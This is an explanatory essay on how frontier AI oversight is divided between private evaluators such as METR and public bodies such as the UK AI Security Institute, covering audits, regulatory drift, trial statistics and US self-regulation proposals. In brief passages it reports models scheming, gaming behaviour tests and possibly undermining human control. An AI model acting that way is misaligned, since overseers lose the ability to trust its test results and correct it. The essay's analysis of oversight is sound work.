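# Private technical experts and a public agency in AI oversight: how the work is divided and whether the division lasts

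## The tasks of AI oversight and who can perform them

AI oversight means checking whether the companies that build the most capable general AI models keep those models' risks within acceptable bounds, and making them do so when they don't. These companies, called frontier developers, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Each law sets its own threshold for who counts as a frontier developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) includes developers whose models are no more than a year behind the state of the art.

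Many proposals for overseeing AI companies divide the work between private experts and a government agency. The experts test the models, because they can revise their tests as the models change, and the agency is responsible for the public interest. The proposals differ considerably in which tasks they assign to each, and a division that looks clear in a statute can shift once people start working under it. Identifying these differences and shifts requires a more detailed description of the work than "testing" and "regulation".

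### Six functions

Oversight of a frontier developer involves at least these jobs:

1. Setting the acceptable level of risk: how much help with a biological weapon, say, is too much for a model on general release.
2. Writing the tests that will show how close a model comes to that level.
3. Running the tests.
4. Judging the result: deciding whether the evidence puts the model over the line or under it.
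5. Compelling or sanctioning the developer: ordering a delay or a fix, and penalizing a refusal.
6. Supervising the evaluator: checking that whoever tests and judges is competent and honest, and removing those who are not.

Most proposals would give technical evaluation to private bodies, which would write the tests, run them and interpret the results. Setting the acceptable level of risk requires more than technical expertise. A biologist can estimate how many days of work a model would save a weapon-maker, but deciding how many days the public should tolerate takes more than knowledge of biology.

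Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood, argues in a post on the forum LessWrong that running tests and judging their results call for different skills and perhaps different organizations. The post calls these tasks "fact generation" and "evidence analysis" and criticizes *Frontier AI Auditing*, among other papers, for conflating them. Buck suspects that outsiders should generate only a small share of the relevant facts and that the company should report the rest. An outside judge would then spend most of the time analyzing numbers that someone else produced.

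For some risks, most of the difficulty lies in judging the evidence. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behavior, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests. An evaluator can run such a test flawlessly and still not know what the score means. Cotra concludes that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

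### The actors

Developers do most of the oversight work today. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes a two-stage process. A company's internal team first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the company adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders may then confirm the company's results, attack the same question with other methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. The developer chooses when and how deeply to involve them. The Forum concedes that no technical standards for such tests exist yet, which makes it hard to compare results from different assessors.

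There are few private evaluators. METR, a nonprofit, tests what frontier models can do on their own and has recently focused on whether they can automate AI research and development (AI R&D). Apollo Research is best known for testing models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Older firms have also begun to enter the field. The consultancy Accenture now does evaluations for Anthropic, as does the biosecurity group SecureBio.

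The UK and US governments both run prominent testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release and helps to develop good practice, but it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The American body is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill,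 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). Its mandate is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center's job also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it partly promotes the industry it tests.

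Legislatures can assign any of the six functions to any of these bodies, or create new ones. Courts decide whether such an assignment is lawful and hear challenges to sanctions. When someone sues after an accident, courts also rule on whether a company took reasonable care.

### One release, function by function

Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. It comes in two versions, Fable and Mythos, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations must apply to use it.

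Anthropic set the acceptable level of risk in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, explains the policy's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

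Several parties wrote and ran the tests. In one biology exercise that Anthropic reported, teams worked on difficult scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier model Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. AISI also tested the model. METR chose its own tasks, including a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) had API access, so it could send the model requests as a customer does, and it also used a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at the company. The previous round, on Mythos 5.1, shows more clearly how much of the evidence in such an exercise comes from the developer. Anthropic gave METR (2026) scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and one staff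 interview, and METR had ten business days to run a small number of tests itself. It based its assessment primarily on the company's information and on what it already knew about earlier models.

Anthropic judged from the result that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the documents that came with the release, but complained that nobody outside the company could say what higher number would have changed the answer. The company gathers data, he wrote, and then "Anthropic decides if this crosses a new threshold." He thought the company had decided wrongly on automated AI research, citing METR's estimate, then only days old, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3.

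METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI R&D, but it was uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR looked back at the models Anthropic had in July. It agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish its disagreement about the threshold, but it could not impose a different decision.

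No other outside tester could have ordered Anthropic to hold Mythos back either. AISI and CAISI both rely on voluntary cooperation, and the testers do not enforce any state requirements for developers. Anthropic itself set the restrictions on who may use Mythos.

The remaining task is supervising the evaluator, which hardly anyone was doing. Anthropic picked METR and published its criteria for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should not hold equity in the company. The same announcement gave a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared this arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes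 METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and doubts that METR would pass the independence rules that bind an accountant. The point about revocable authority is hard to answer. The doubt about independence should be weighed against METR's later public statement that Anthropic may have missed its own warning line. No public body is responsible for settling the matter. Brundage and colleagues want one, an "auditor of auditors" that would follow government-approved standards and could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

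### Evaluation, audit, certification and licensing

Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI* that writers on AI use several of these words interchangeably. The confusion matters because the words commit people to different functions.

An evaluation measures what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold, and it doesn't need a pass mark. An audit is an outside check of whether a developer's safety claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard, so someone must set that standard first. METR's tests of Mythos 5.2 were an evaluation. Its review of the developer's risk report was closer to an audit, because METR had non-public data and was checking a claim against a threshold.

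Audits also vary in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that for a frontier developer. To judge what an audit shows, a reader therefore needs to know who chose the systems examined, who chose the questions and who controlled publication.

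A certificate states that a company or model met a standard on a given date, so that others can rely on the finding. Customers or insurers may insist on a certificate, but a product is not illegal just because it lacks one. A license is permission from the state to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and the state can withdraw it. Licensing is therefore a form of compulsion, while the other three tasks produce information that someone with power may or may not use.

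A government can also license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check AI developers, usually in competition with one another. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) goes further by writing and enforcing binding rules for the industry that funds it. An American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates securities brokers. In both designs, a public supervising agency approves and checks the private body and can overrule it. FINRA's supervising agency is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

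### Drift

Drift is a lasting change in who in fact sets standards, tests, decides or sanctions, whether or not the law has changed. Suppose a law leaves test design to private evaluators, and ten years later every evaluator copies its tests from an agency handbook. The agency now in effect designs the tests, although nobody amended the law.

The handbook is plausible. CAISSI has drafted guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user, and NIST is taking public comments on the draft until February 22, 2027. Evaluators are free to ignore such guidance. But if courts and insurers came to treat it as the only respectable method, CAISSI would in effect be writing the tests, even though no one had decided that it should.

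An observer can look for drift by asking who writes the standard that people actually follow, whose finding is final, who pays, and who holds the data. Asking these questions once gives only a baseline. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, records that in August 2026 the company revised two of its own thresholds, for automated AI R&D and for new biological and chemical weapons. That was not drift, because the company was responsible for writing the thresholds both before and after the change. It would be drift if a public agency had been given that responsibility and the company's revisions took effect anyway.

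METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, so a later move to charging developers fees would be a change worth recording. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication, though METR approved the final text. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's deeper study of research inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up its competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Employee-like access therefore informs the evaluator, but readers outside both organizations still have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

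Authority can shift to the agency as the private body's decisions increasingly need official approval. In securities regulation, this is called the federalization of self-regulation. Authority can also shift to the companies when evaluators or officials favor the interests of those they oversee, which is called capture. Or it can shift to the political executive (in the United States, the president and the White House staff), which may take over decisions that law or custom had left to an agency.

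The White House settled the details of voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities in August 2026, but an official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This secrecy makes it very hard for outsiders to tell who writes the standard. It may be an early sign that authority has moved, but it does not prove it.

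All of these movements probably happen faster when the agency can no longer judge the technical work. It may approve whatever the evaluators send it, which suits the companies if they have influence over the evaluators. It may demand paperwork that it does understand, so that the evaluators spend more of their effort on its forms. It also has little expert standing to resist instructions from the White House.

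Drift differs from reform in how the change happens. In a reform, someone with the authority to reassign a function does so openly and gives reasons that others can contest. A legislature that debates a failed private scheme and transfers the scheme's powers to an agency has reformed the system, even if the new arrangement is worse. Drift may turn out well, since evaluators who copy a good agency handbook might test better than before. It is still objectionable because nobody had to defend the change and nobody in particular is accountable for the result.

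Real cases can mix deliberate change with drift. Anthropic publicly announced METR's wider access and explained why, so that step was deliberate. Whether it shifts any authority depends on what happens the first time METR reports something the company would rather keep quiet, and on whether METR keeps the access. Older industries have had decades in which drift could appear, but little in AI oversight has lasted long enough to show it. Even AISI had only three years of testing experience to draw on in October 2026.

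## The argument for private evaluation and public authority

The usual argument for letting private experts test AI models under a public agency has four premises:

1. Frontier models change faster than agencies can write rules.
2. The people able to test them work in the private sector, and public pay can't attract them.
3. Officials who answer to the public should decide how much risk is acceptable.
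4. The technical work can stay separate from that decision.

The argument for putting private evaluators under a public agency is that the evaluators bring speed and expertise and the agency provides accountability. This argument holds only if the two jobs can be separated. If an evaluator's technical choices determine how much danger the public accepts, then a private party is making the public's decision, even if an official signs it.

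Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which their proposal would regulate. They argue that governments have a "technical deficit", meaning that legislators and agencies don't know enough to turn public demands into requirements developers could follow. Governments tend to respond by leaving the details to industry standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of people employed by the companies that will adopt the standards. This produces a "democratic deficit", because choices about values pass to people whom voters can't remove. Hadfield and Clark would have the government set the outcomes and license several competing private regulators to work out the methods. Each company would have to hire one, and a regulator that failed to achieve the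 government's outcomes could lose its license.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described the same division in August 2026, in which the government protects the public interest but doesn't try to rebuild the companies' expertise inside an agency. Cato doubts that the division would remain this clear, given what happened in securities regulation. It wants a federal agency to make, or promptly review, any decision that forces a company to disclose information, suspends a model or bars a developer from the market.

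### Speed

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, followed by Fable 5.1 and, on November 9, Fable 5.2. These are only the named versions, and Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers were already adjusting their models almost weekly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

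A major US federal rule commonly takes more than a year, because the agency has to publish a proposal, collect comments, answer them and prepare for lawsuits. Even NIST's non-binding draft guidance on measuring uplift is open for comment until 15 weeks after the release of Fable 5.2. Legislation can be slower still. The European Union's AI Act was proposed in 2021, and lawmakers had to revise it late in the process because ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime (Hadfield, 2026, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*). Ball gives an example of what goes wrong when a rule describes the technology too closely. Several laws and bills defined frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers then began to get large gains from a later stage of training that teaches models to reason at length, and many of the thresholds would have missed the resulting models.

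The premise holds for formal rules, but not for everything a government does. The state can't write a considered standard in a week, but it can act that quickly if it is willing to improvise. Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, reports that the government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations, and that neither side now seems to find this way of working satisfactory.

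The evidence that private bodies can update tests and standards quickly is thin and mixed. Evaluators do change their tests between releases, as METR did between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, but standards have been slower. The EU left much of the AI Act's technical detail to private European standards bodies. Three years after the act was proposed, 12 standardization requests were still under discussion in the committee responsible, according to Stein, Gandhi and colleagues in *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 comparison of auditing in nine industries. The Frontier Model Forum has a strong incentive to move quickly, yet it concedes that the industry has no technical standards for its own capability tests. Anthropic did revise two of its risk thresholds in August 2026, but a company can change its own policy without anyone's consent, while a private regulator would usually need the consent of a board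 and a supervising agency.

Thomas favors a self-regulatory organization but expects that, without outside pressure, it would write a single set of rules that satisfies the statute "and then stop." He would therefore let the agency demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the organization's response is inadequate. On this view, much of the organization's speed would come from the threat of agency action. Ball's private bodies would audit each developer once a year, which is slow for products that change every week.

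The premise about speed therefore supports keeping test methods out of binding rules, so that evaluators can change them freely. It gives much less reason to think the evaluators must be private, because AISI, a public body, issues no rules and so revises its tests without rulemaking.

### Expertise and pay

Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. Stein and colleagues give $122,000 as the salary of a cybersecurity analyst in the nuclear industry, where public bodies do much of the auditing themselves. A nuclear regulator can roughly match market pay, but an AI regulator on a civil service pay scale cannot come close.

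Thomas admits that the obstacle is political. Congress could in theory let an agency hire outside the pay scale, fund it with industry fees and exempt it from the usual rulemaking timetable. But he argues that Congress has never given a direct regulator that combination, though it has repeatedly given it to self-regulatory organizations. His claim is about how Congress behaves, and AISI shows what can happen under another legislature.

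DSIT, the British department that houses AISI, reports that the institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. AISI says its early recruits included senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of its job offers pay between £65,000 and £145,000, plus an unusually generous pension. The top of that range is about $195,000, or a fifth of Thomas's benchmark.

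The institute has not lacked money recently either. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for its testing, research and work on technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is about $161 million, enough to employ about 160 engineers for a year even at $1 million each.

There is also some evidence of how good the tests were, which is hard to judge from the number of models tested. Brundage and colleagues, who favor private auditing, report that pre-release testing by AISI and its American counterpart found safety problems that developers then fixed. Ball concedes in a footnote that both institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable staff, and he does not list hiring among the problems peculiar to government.

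AISI is only one institute. Some people will take an 80% pay cut to work on an urgent problem near the center of government, but nobody knows how many, or how long they stay. AISI also doesn't have to do what a regulator does, such as defend its findings in court or process every developer's paperwork by a deadline. A lab staffed by enthusiasts may therefore not scale up into an inspectorate. AISI does show, however, that some people capable of testing frontier models will work for public pay.

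AISI's recruitment does not refute Hadfield's version of the premise. She argues that the knowledge gap is only partly about hiring, because most knowledge about frontier models is held inside the companies. Regulators can buy a car and crash it, or read the patent on a medical device, but nobody outside the company can examine a proprietary model in this way. A tester who sends it prompts over the internet can't easily tell whether the company later altered the model, or even which model answered a given prompt.

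This is right, but it applies equally to a private evaluator. METR had to base its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic. Better access would narrow the gap, and the law can compel it, while a private body can only negotiate for it. Hadfield herself proposes a compulsory register in which developers would confidentially tell the government about a model's size, training data, test results and known risks, partly so that officials could build expertise. Ball would reply that companies will be more candid with a neutral private body than with a regulator who might use the information against them. That may be true of details that companies volunteer, but it is less persuasive for facts they would rather keep from everyone.

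Hadfield and Clark also argue that even if an agency could hire the best engineers, those engineers would have little incentive or support to invent new ways of regulating: "This is just not what the public sector is good at." Hadfield returned to the point in June 2026 in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. She argues for licensing private verifiers, rather than simply having Congress fund CAISI to run the tests, because the tests don't exist yet. Researchers can attack a model and learn a great deal, but they can't say when they have done enough to call it safe. In her view, a licensed market would draw money and talent into building that science, which now depends on a few small organizations such as METR and Apollo Research.

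AISI also complicates this argument. It built Inspect, an open-source platform for running evaluations. DSIT describes Inspect as an international reference point, though AISI is part of the department, so this is not an independent assessment. Still, with Inspect, a public body has built the kind of tool that Hadfield and Clark expected only a market to produce. A market might still produce more such tools, but for now that is a forecast.

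Two other reasons for private evaluation would remain even if every agency could hire as well as AISI has. First, a public agency may not stay well funded. Ball points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls have often had bipartisan support, yet Congress has left the bureau with too little money and outdated computer systems. Second, a single AI regulator would give every profession threatened by AI one place to lobby. Ball imagines lawyers or doctors pressing for a rule that a licensed human must review the model's work. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditing keeps control over AI from concentrating in one institution.

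Long-term funding and the distribution of power are stronger reasons for private evaluation than salaries are, but evaluators who compete for developers' business also gain a motive to please them.

### Tests that need secrets

Some tests depend on information that only the state can release. An evaluator grading a model's answer about weapon design needs to know the right answer, which a government may keep secret. Knowing about unpublished weaknesses in defenses helps an evaluator judge whether a hacking technique matters. Thomas expects sensitive cyber and biological tests to require security clearances, which foreign nationals cannot get. The SEC is one candidate to supervise an AI regulator, and he considers its lack of a system for handling such work a drawback.

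The Commerce Department's testing center has a mandate for unclassified tests even on cyberattacks and chemical weapons, so a dangerous subject doesn't by itself make a test secret. Stein and colleagues look instead at what the tester has to see. Running a benchmark over an ordinary customer connection requires little sensitive information, but examining a very capable model's internals, or finding reliable ways around its safeguards, can produce a guide to misusing it. They recommend security clearances for people who do that kind of work.

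Private employees can hold security clearances, as defense contractors' staff do, so secrecy doesn't rule out private evaluation. But the government decides who gets a clearance, and can therefore choose the evaluators without saying so. Outsiders can't check the results either. Private evaluation is therefore least independent of the state for some of the worst harms, because evaluating them involves classified information.

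### Who decides what is acceptable

Hadfield and Clark accept private standards in some cases. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. Everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode, so engineers could settle the standards among themselves. Hadfield and Clark contrast this with a 2021 International Organization for Standardization publication on bias in AI systems, which offers a set of statistical measures. Hadfield points out that many such measures are incompatible, so a hiring system that satisfies one may fail another. Choosing a measure means choosing which applicants will bear the errors, and engineers have no special claim to make that choice.

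The principle is sound, but officials have seldom acted on it. Hadfield and Clark found that the proposed EU act required companies to manage risk but gave them almost no guidance on how much risk was acceptable. Three years later, Hadfield wrote that governments had still not specified how to conduct adversarial tests or what result would be good enough. Companies have decided by default. The Great American AI Act, a House bill that Hadfield supports, would give the decision to CAISI, working with the White House science office and national security agencies.

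Supporters of private evaluation also disagree about which officials should decide. Ball thinks legislatures should weigh the gains from AI against its harms, and he distrusts agencies that try to do it for them. The government commission he proposes would license private bodies based on their technical ability but would have no broad power to make rules. The private bodies would publish the safety standards, and lawmakers could add measurable targets once there was data on actual harms. At first, private bodies would therefore decide much about what risk is acceptable. Ball accepts the premises about speed and expertise but only a weaker version of the one about accountability.

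Britain is an example of this division without a private party. AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29, 2026, and the institute published a notice of the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

Burnham read passages from AISI to a parliamentary committee. In one of them, according to the transcript Byrne posted in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. AISI also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham called for an agreement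 among the G20 countries in 2027. Technical staff had assessed the evidence, while Burnham, an elected politician, answered questions about what to do.

The American order against Fable 5 also came from public officials. But Anthropic disputed that the technique behind the order was dangerous, and complained that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. Voters can't easily hold officials accountable for a decision if they don't know the reasons for it.

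### Where a test becomes a policy

Suppose an agency decides that developers may release a model only if it succeeds at a dangerous task less than 5% of the time. The agency leaves the testing to a licensed evaluator, who runs the task 30 times, and the model fails every time. Is that enough to show that the model meets the limit?

Thirty failures in 30 attempts are weak evidence that a model's true success rate is below 5%, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time still has a 21% chance of failing all 30 (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95% upper bound, the highest true success rate that would still produce a run of failures this long 5% of the time. For n failures and no successes, the bound p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n.

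| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the true success rate | Chance that a model with a true rate of 5% gives this result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 30 | 10% | 21% |
| 59 | just under 5% | just under 5% |
| 300 | 1% | about 1 in 5 million |

An evaluator can truthfully report seeing no successes after either 30 trials or 300. But 30 trials are too few to show, at this level of confidence, that any model meets the agency's limit, while 300 trials without a success can show that a model is well inside it.

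The burden of proof matters at least as much, because the same 5% limit in the agency's rule can produce a strict test or a lenient one. Suppose the model fails unless the evaluator can show that its success rate is below 5%, and the evaluator runs 59 trials. A single success is then enough to fail the model, so a model with a true rate of 1% would fail about 45% of the time. Now suppose the model passes unless the evaluator can show that its rate is above 5%. At the same level of confidence, it could succeed in four of 30 trials, an observed rate of 13%, and still pass.

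It also matters what counts as one attempt, because someone who tries 14 times, with an independent 5% chance of success each time, has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Test results also depend on the evaluator's effort. A model may fail because it lacks an ability, or because the evaluator gave it poor tools and too little time. AISI warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability, and that readers should interpret any result in light of the computing budget behind it, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Running more trials at the same budget doesn't solve this problem. Three hundred low-budget attempts give a precise estimate of how often the model succeeds on a low budget, but the public presumably cares about how often it would succeed for a determined attacker.

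The agency would have difficulty fixing all these choices in advance by specifying the number of trials, the burden of proof, the computing budget and the tools. Drug regulation works somewhat like this, but Hadfield notes that drug developers can draw on established science about which risks to look for and how to analyze a trial. Frontier AI has no such science. Going from 30 trials to 300 also takes ten times the work, which may be tolerable for an automated test but is unworkable for an exercise in which teams of biologists spend days with a model. The agency would also need to understand the tests well enough to write the specification. It would then have to revise the specification whenever better tools appeared, which would bring back the slow rulemaking that private evaluation was meant to avoid.

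Some of the choices, however, rarely need updating. The confidence level and the burden of proof don't depend on which model is under test, so an agency could set them in public and leave them unchanged for years. A description of the attacker, such as a skilled person with a month and $50,000, would stay current longer than a computing budget in dollars. The evaluator would turn that description into a test and publish the settings, and the agency could order a repeat if the effort looked weak. Cato similarly proposes that CAISI set the capability thresholds and a minimum standard of testing for all the private evaluators. The evaluator would still make judgments that affect public safety, but the agency would have made the most important ones.

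Hadfield and Clark would have the government judge private regulators on outcomes instead of specifying tests. This is attractive for self-driving cars, where a government can count accidents and see which regulators' clients have too many, but it works poorly for rare catastrophes. In biology, Hadfield's example of an outcome is that a model should not raise the risk of a non-state group developing a bioweapon above the risk from existing tools. No government can wait to observe that outcome, so it has to rely on tests that predict it and judge whether those tests are good enough.

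### Which audits the state should run itself

Stein and colleagues instead divide the work by how critical each audit is, and they expect the state to do some of the technical work. Their nine cases range from aircraft certification and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants to radio devices and company accounts. They scored each case on factors such as the uncertainty and severity of its risks, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information involved. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these scores were high and a few companies dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies help collect the evidence and then judge it. For company accounts, where there are many firms and the information is less sensitive, private auditors do most of the auditing.

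They turn this pattern into a procedure. A policymaker first asks whether the audit is critical enough to need an auditor whom the company did not choose. The policymaker then asks who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. The answers indicate whether the auditor should be a public body, an outside expert appointed by a public body, or a private firm selected by the company.

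For frontier AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks, involve sensitive information and require "white-box" or "gray-box" access, meaning full or partial access to a model's inner workings. Publicly appointed experts could also take part. A private market under public oversight could handle governance audits, most security audits and "black-box" benchmarks, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU might need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. AISI's technical staff would be at the low end of that estimate.

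The study describes how auditing regimes are arranged but doesn't measure whether they work. It assumes that an arrangement that fits an industry's risks will tend to be effective. Some of its measures are crude, such as counting news results to gauge public concern, and nine cases can't establish a cause. Stein and colleagues call their staffing figure a first approximation. Still, their findings count against the idea that private bodies should take the lead because the technology is new. In aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and several other fields, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information and wrote more standardized guidelines, and private auditors later took over some of the work. Hadfield wants private evaluators now because the tests don't exist yet. If AI follows the pattern in the study, the missing tests are a reason for the state to begin by testing the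 most dangerous capabilities itself.

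## How current laws and proposals divide the work

In several of the industries that Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies did much of the early auditing, but American lawmakers have mostly started with private evaluators. Of the three main federal proposals on frontier AI in December 2026, only the draft SAFE AI Act would have government employees test the models. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would rely on licensed private verifiers. California has a voluntary scheme for such verifiers, and Illinois requires annual audits but doesn't license the auditors. The Treasury Secretary, Google and the head of Google's AI laboratory have backed a single self-regulatory organization modeled on FINRA.

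Only the state schemes have become law. All three federal proposals would let a public official stop a dangerous model. They differ on whether a developer must wait for that official's permission, and on how much a private body decides before the official sees anything.

### A single self-regulatory organization

Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that support for an AI version of FINRA grew in July 2026 after Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a "Standards Body" that the federal government would oversee and industry would mostly fund. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. It would also write the tests and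 work with federal agencies and the National Labs to run those that bear on national security.

Hassabis would begin with a voluntary scheme in which developers share a model up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its tests worked, passing them would become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States. The essay leaves open who would decide that the tests worked and who would enforce the requirement. The body that writes the tests would also set the pass mark, so an organization funded mostly by the industry would decide how much risk the public accepts, unless its federal supervisor overruled it.

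The developers would help write the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to revise them perhaps every quarter and eventually to write its own, which developers wouldn't see in advance and so couldn't train their models to pass. That order makes sense if the body needs time to hire people, but it gives developers the most influence over the first standards. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the developers if the danger became serious enough. Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, so this would probably require something like the antitrust exception for safety work that Thomas wants Congress to write.

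Google had published its own version a month earlier in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). The paper calls the organization a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO) and gives it much less to do at first. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, including risk thresholds, and hire an independent auditor once a year to check that it had followed the framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. The auditor would see a predefined set of documents, such as model cards. The developer could respond to the findings with a plan to fix any problems before the auditor finalized the report. The report would then go to the FARO in confidence.

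Suppose a developer's framework allows it to release a model that gives novices moderate help with a dangerous pathogen. The auditor could confirm that the developer had tested for this and stayed within its limit, but would have no grounds to object to the limit. In this first stage, the developer would keep nearly all the functions it has now.

Google wants the FARO to adopt substantive standards later and wants independent auditors to check models against them, but its paper gives no date for the change and no mechanism that would force it. Thomas worries that a self-regulatory organization would write one set of rules "and then stop." That worry applies with some force to the FARO, which could begin work without writing any technical rules.

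The FINRA label is also less informative than it seems. The precedents Google cites include FINRA, state bar associations, the American Medical Association and the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. Google describes them all as private bodies that enforce binding rules, subject to a government agency's ultimate veto. That description fits the American Medical Association poorly, because doctors can choose not to join it and state medical boards decide who may practice.

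According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis published his essay that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Thomas adds that the new regulator would report to the SEC. The reports leave open who would write the tests, who would pay the testers and who could block a release.

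Under Thomas's blueprint, independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three seats, as they do at FINRA, where the split is 12 to 10. Developers would elect the industry governors. Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but could not vote. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, Thomas relies on the private board for protection from politics.

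A candidate would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones to win a seat. Thomas thinks this would produce independent governors whom the industry respects. It would also let the industry keep out any independent candidate it disliked. The supervising agency could veto a candidate, but it couldn't put forward a tougher one.

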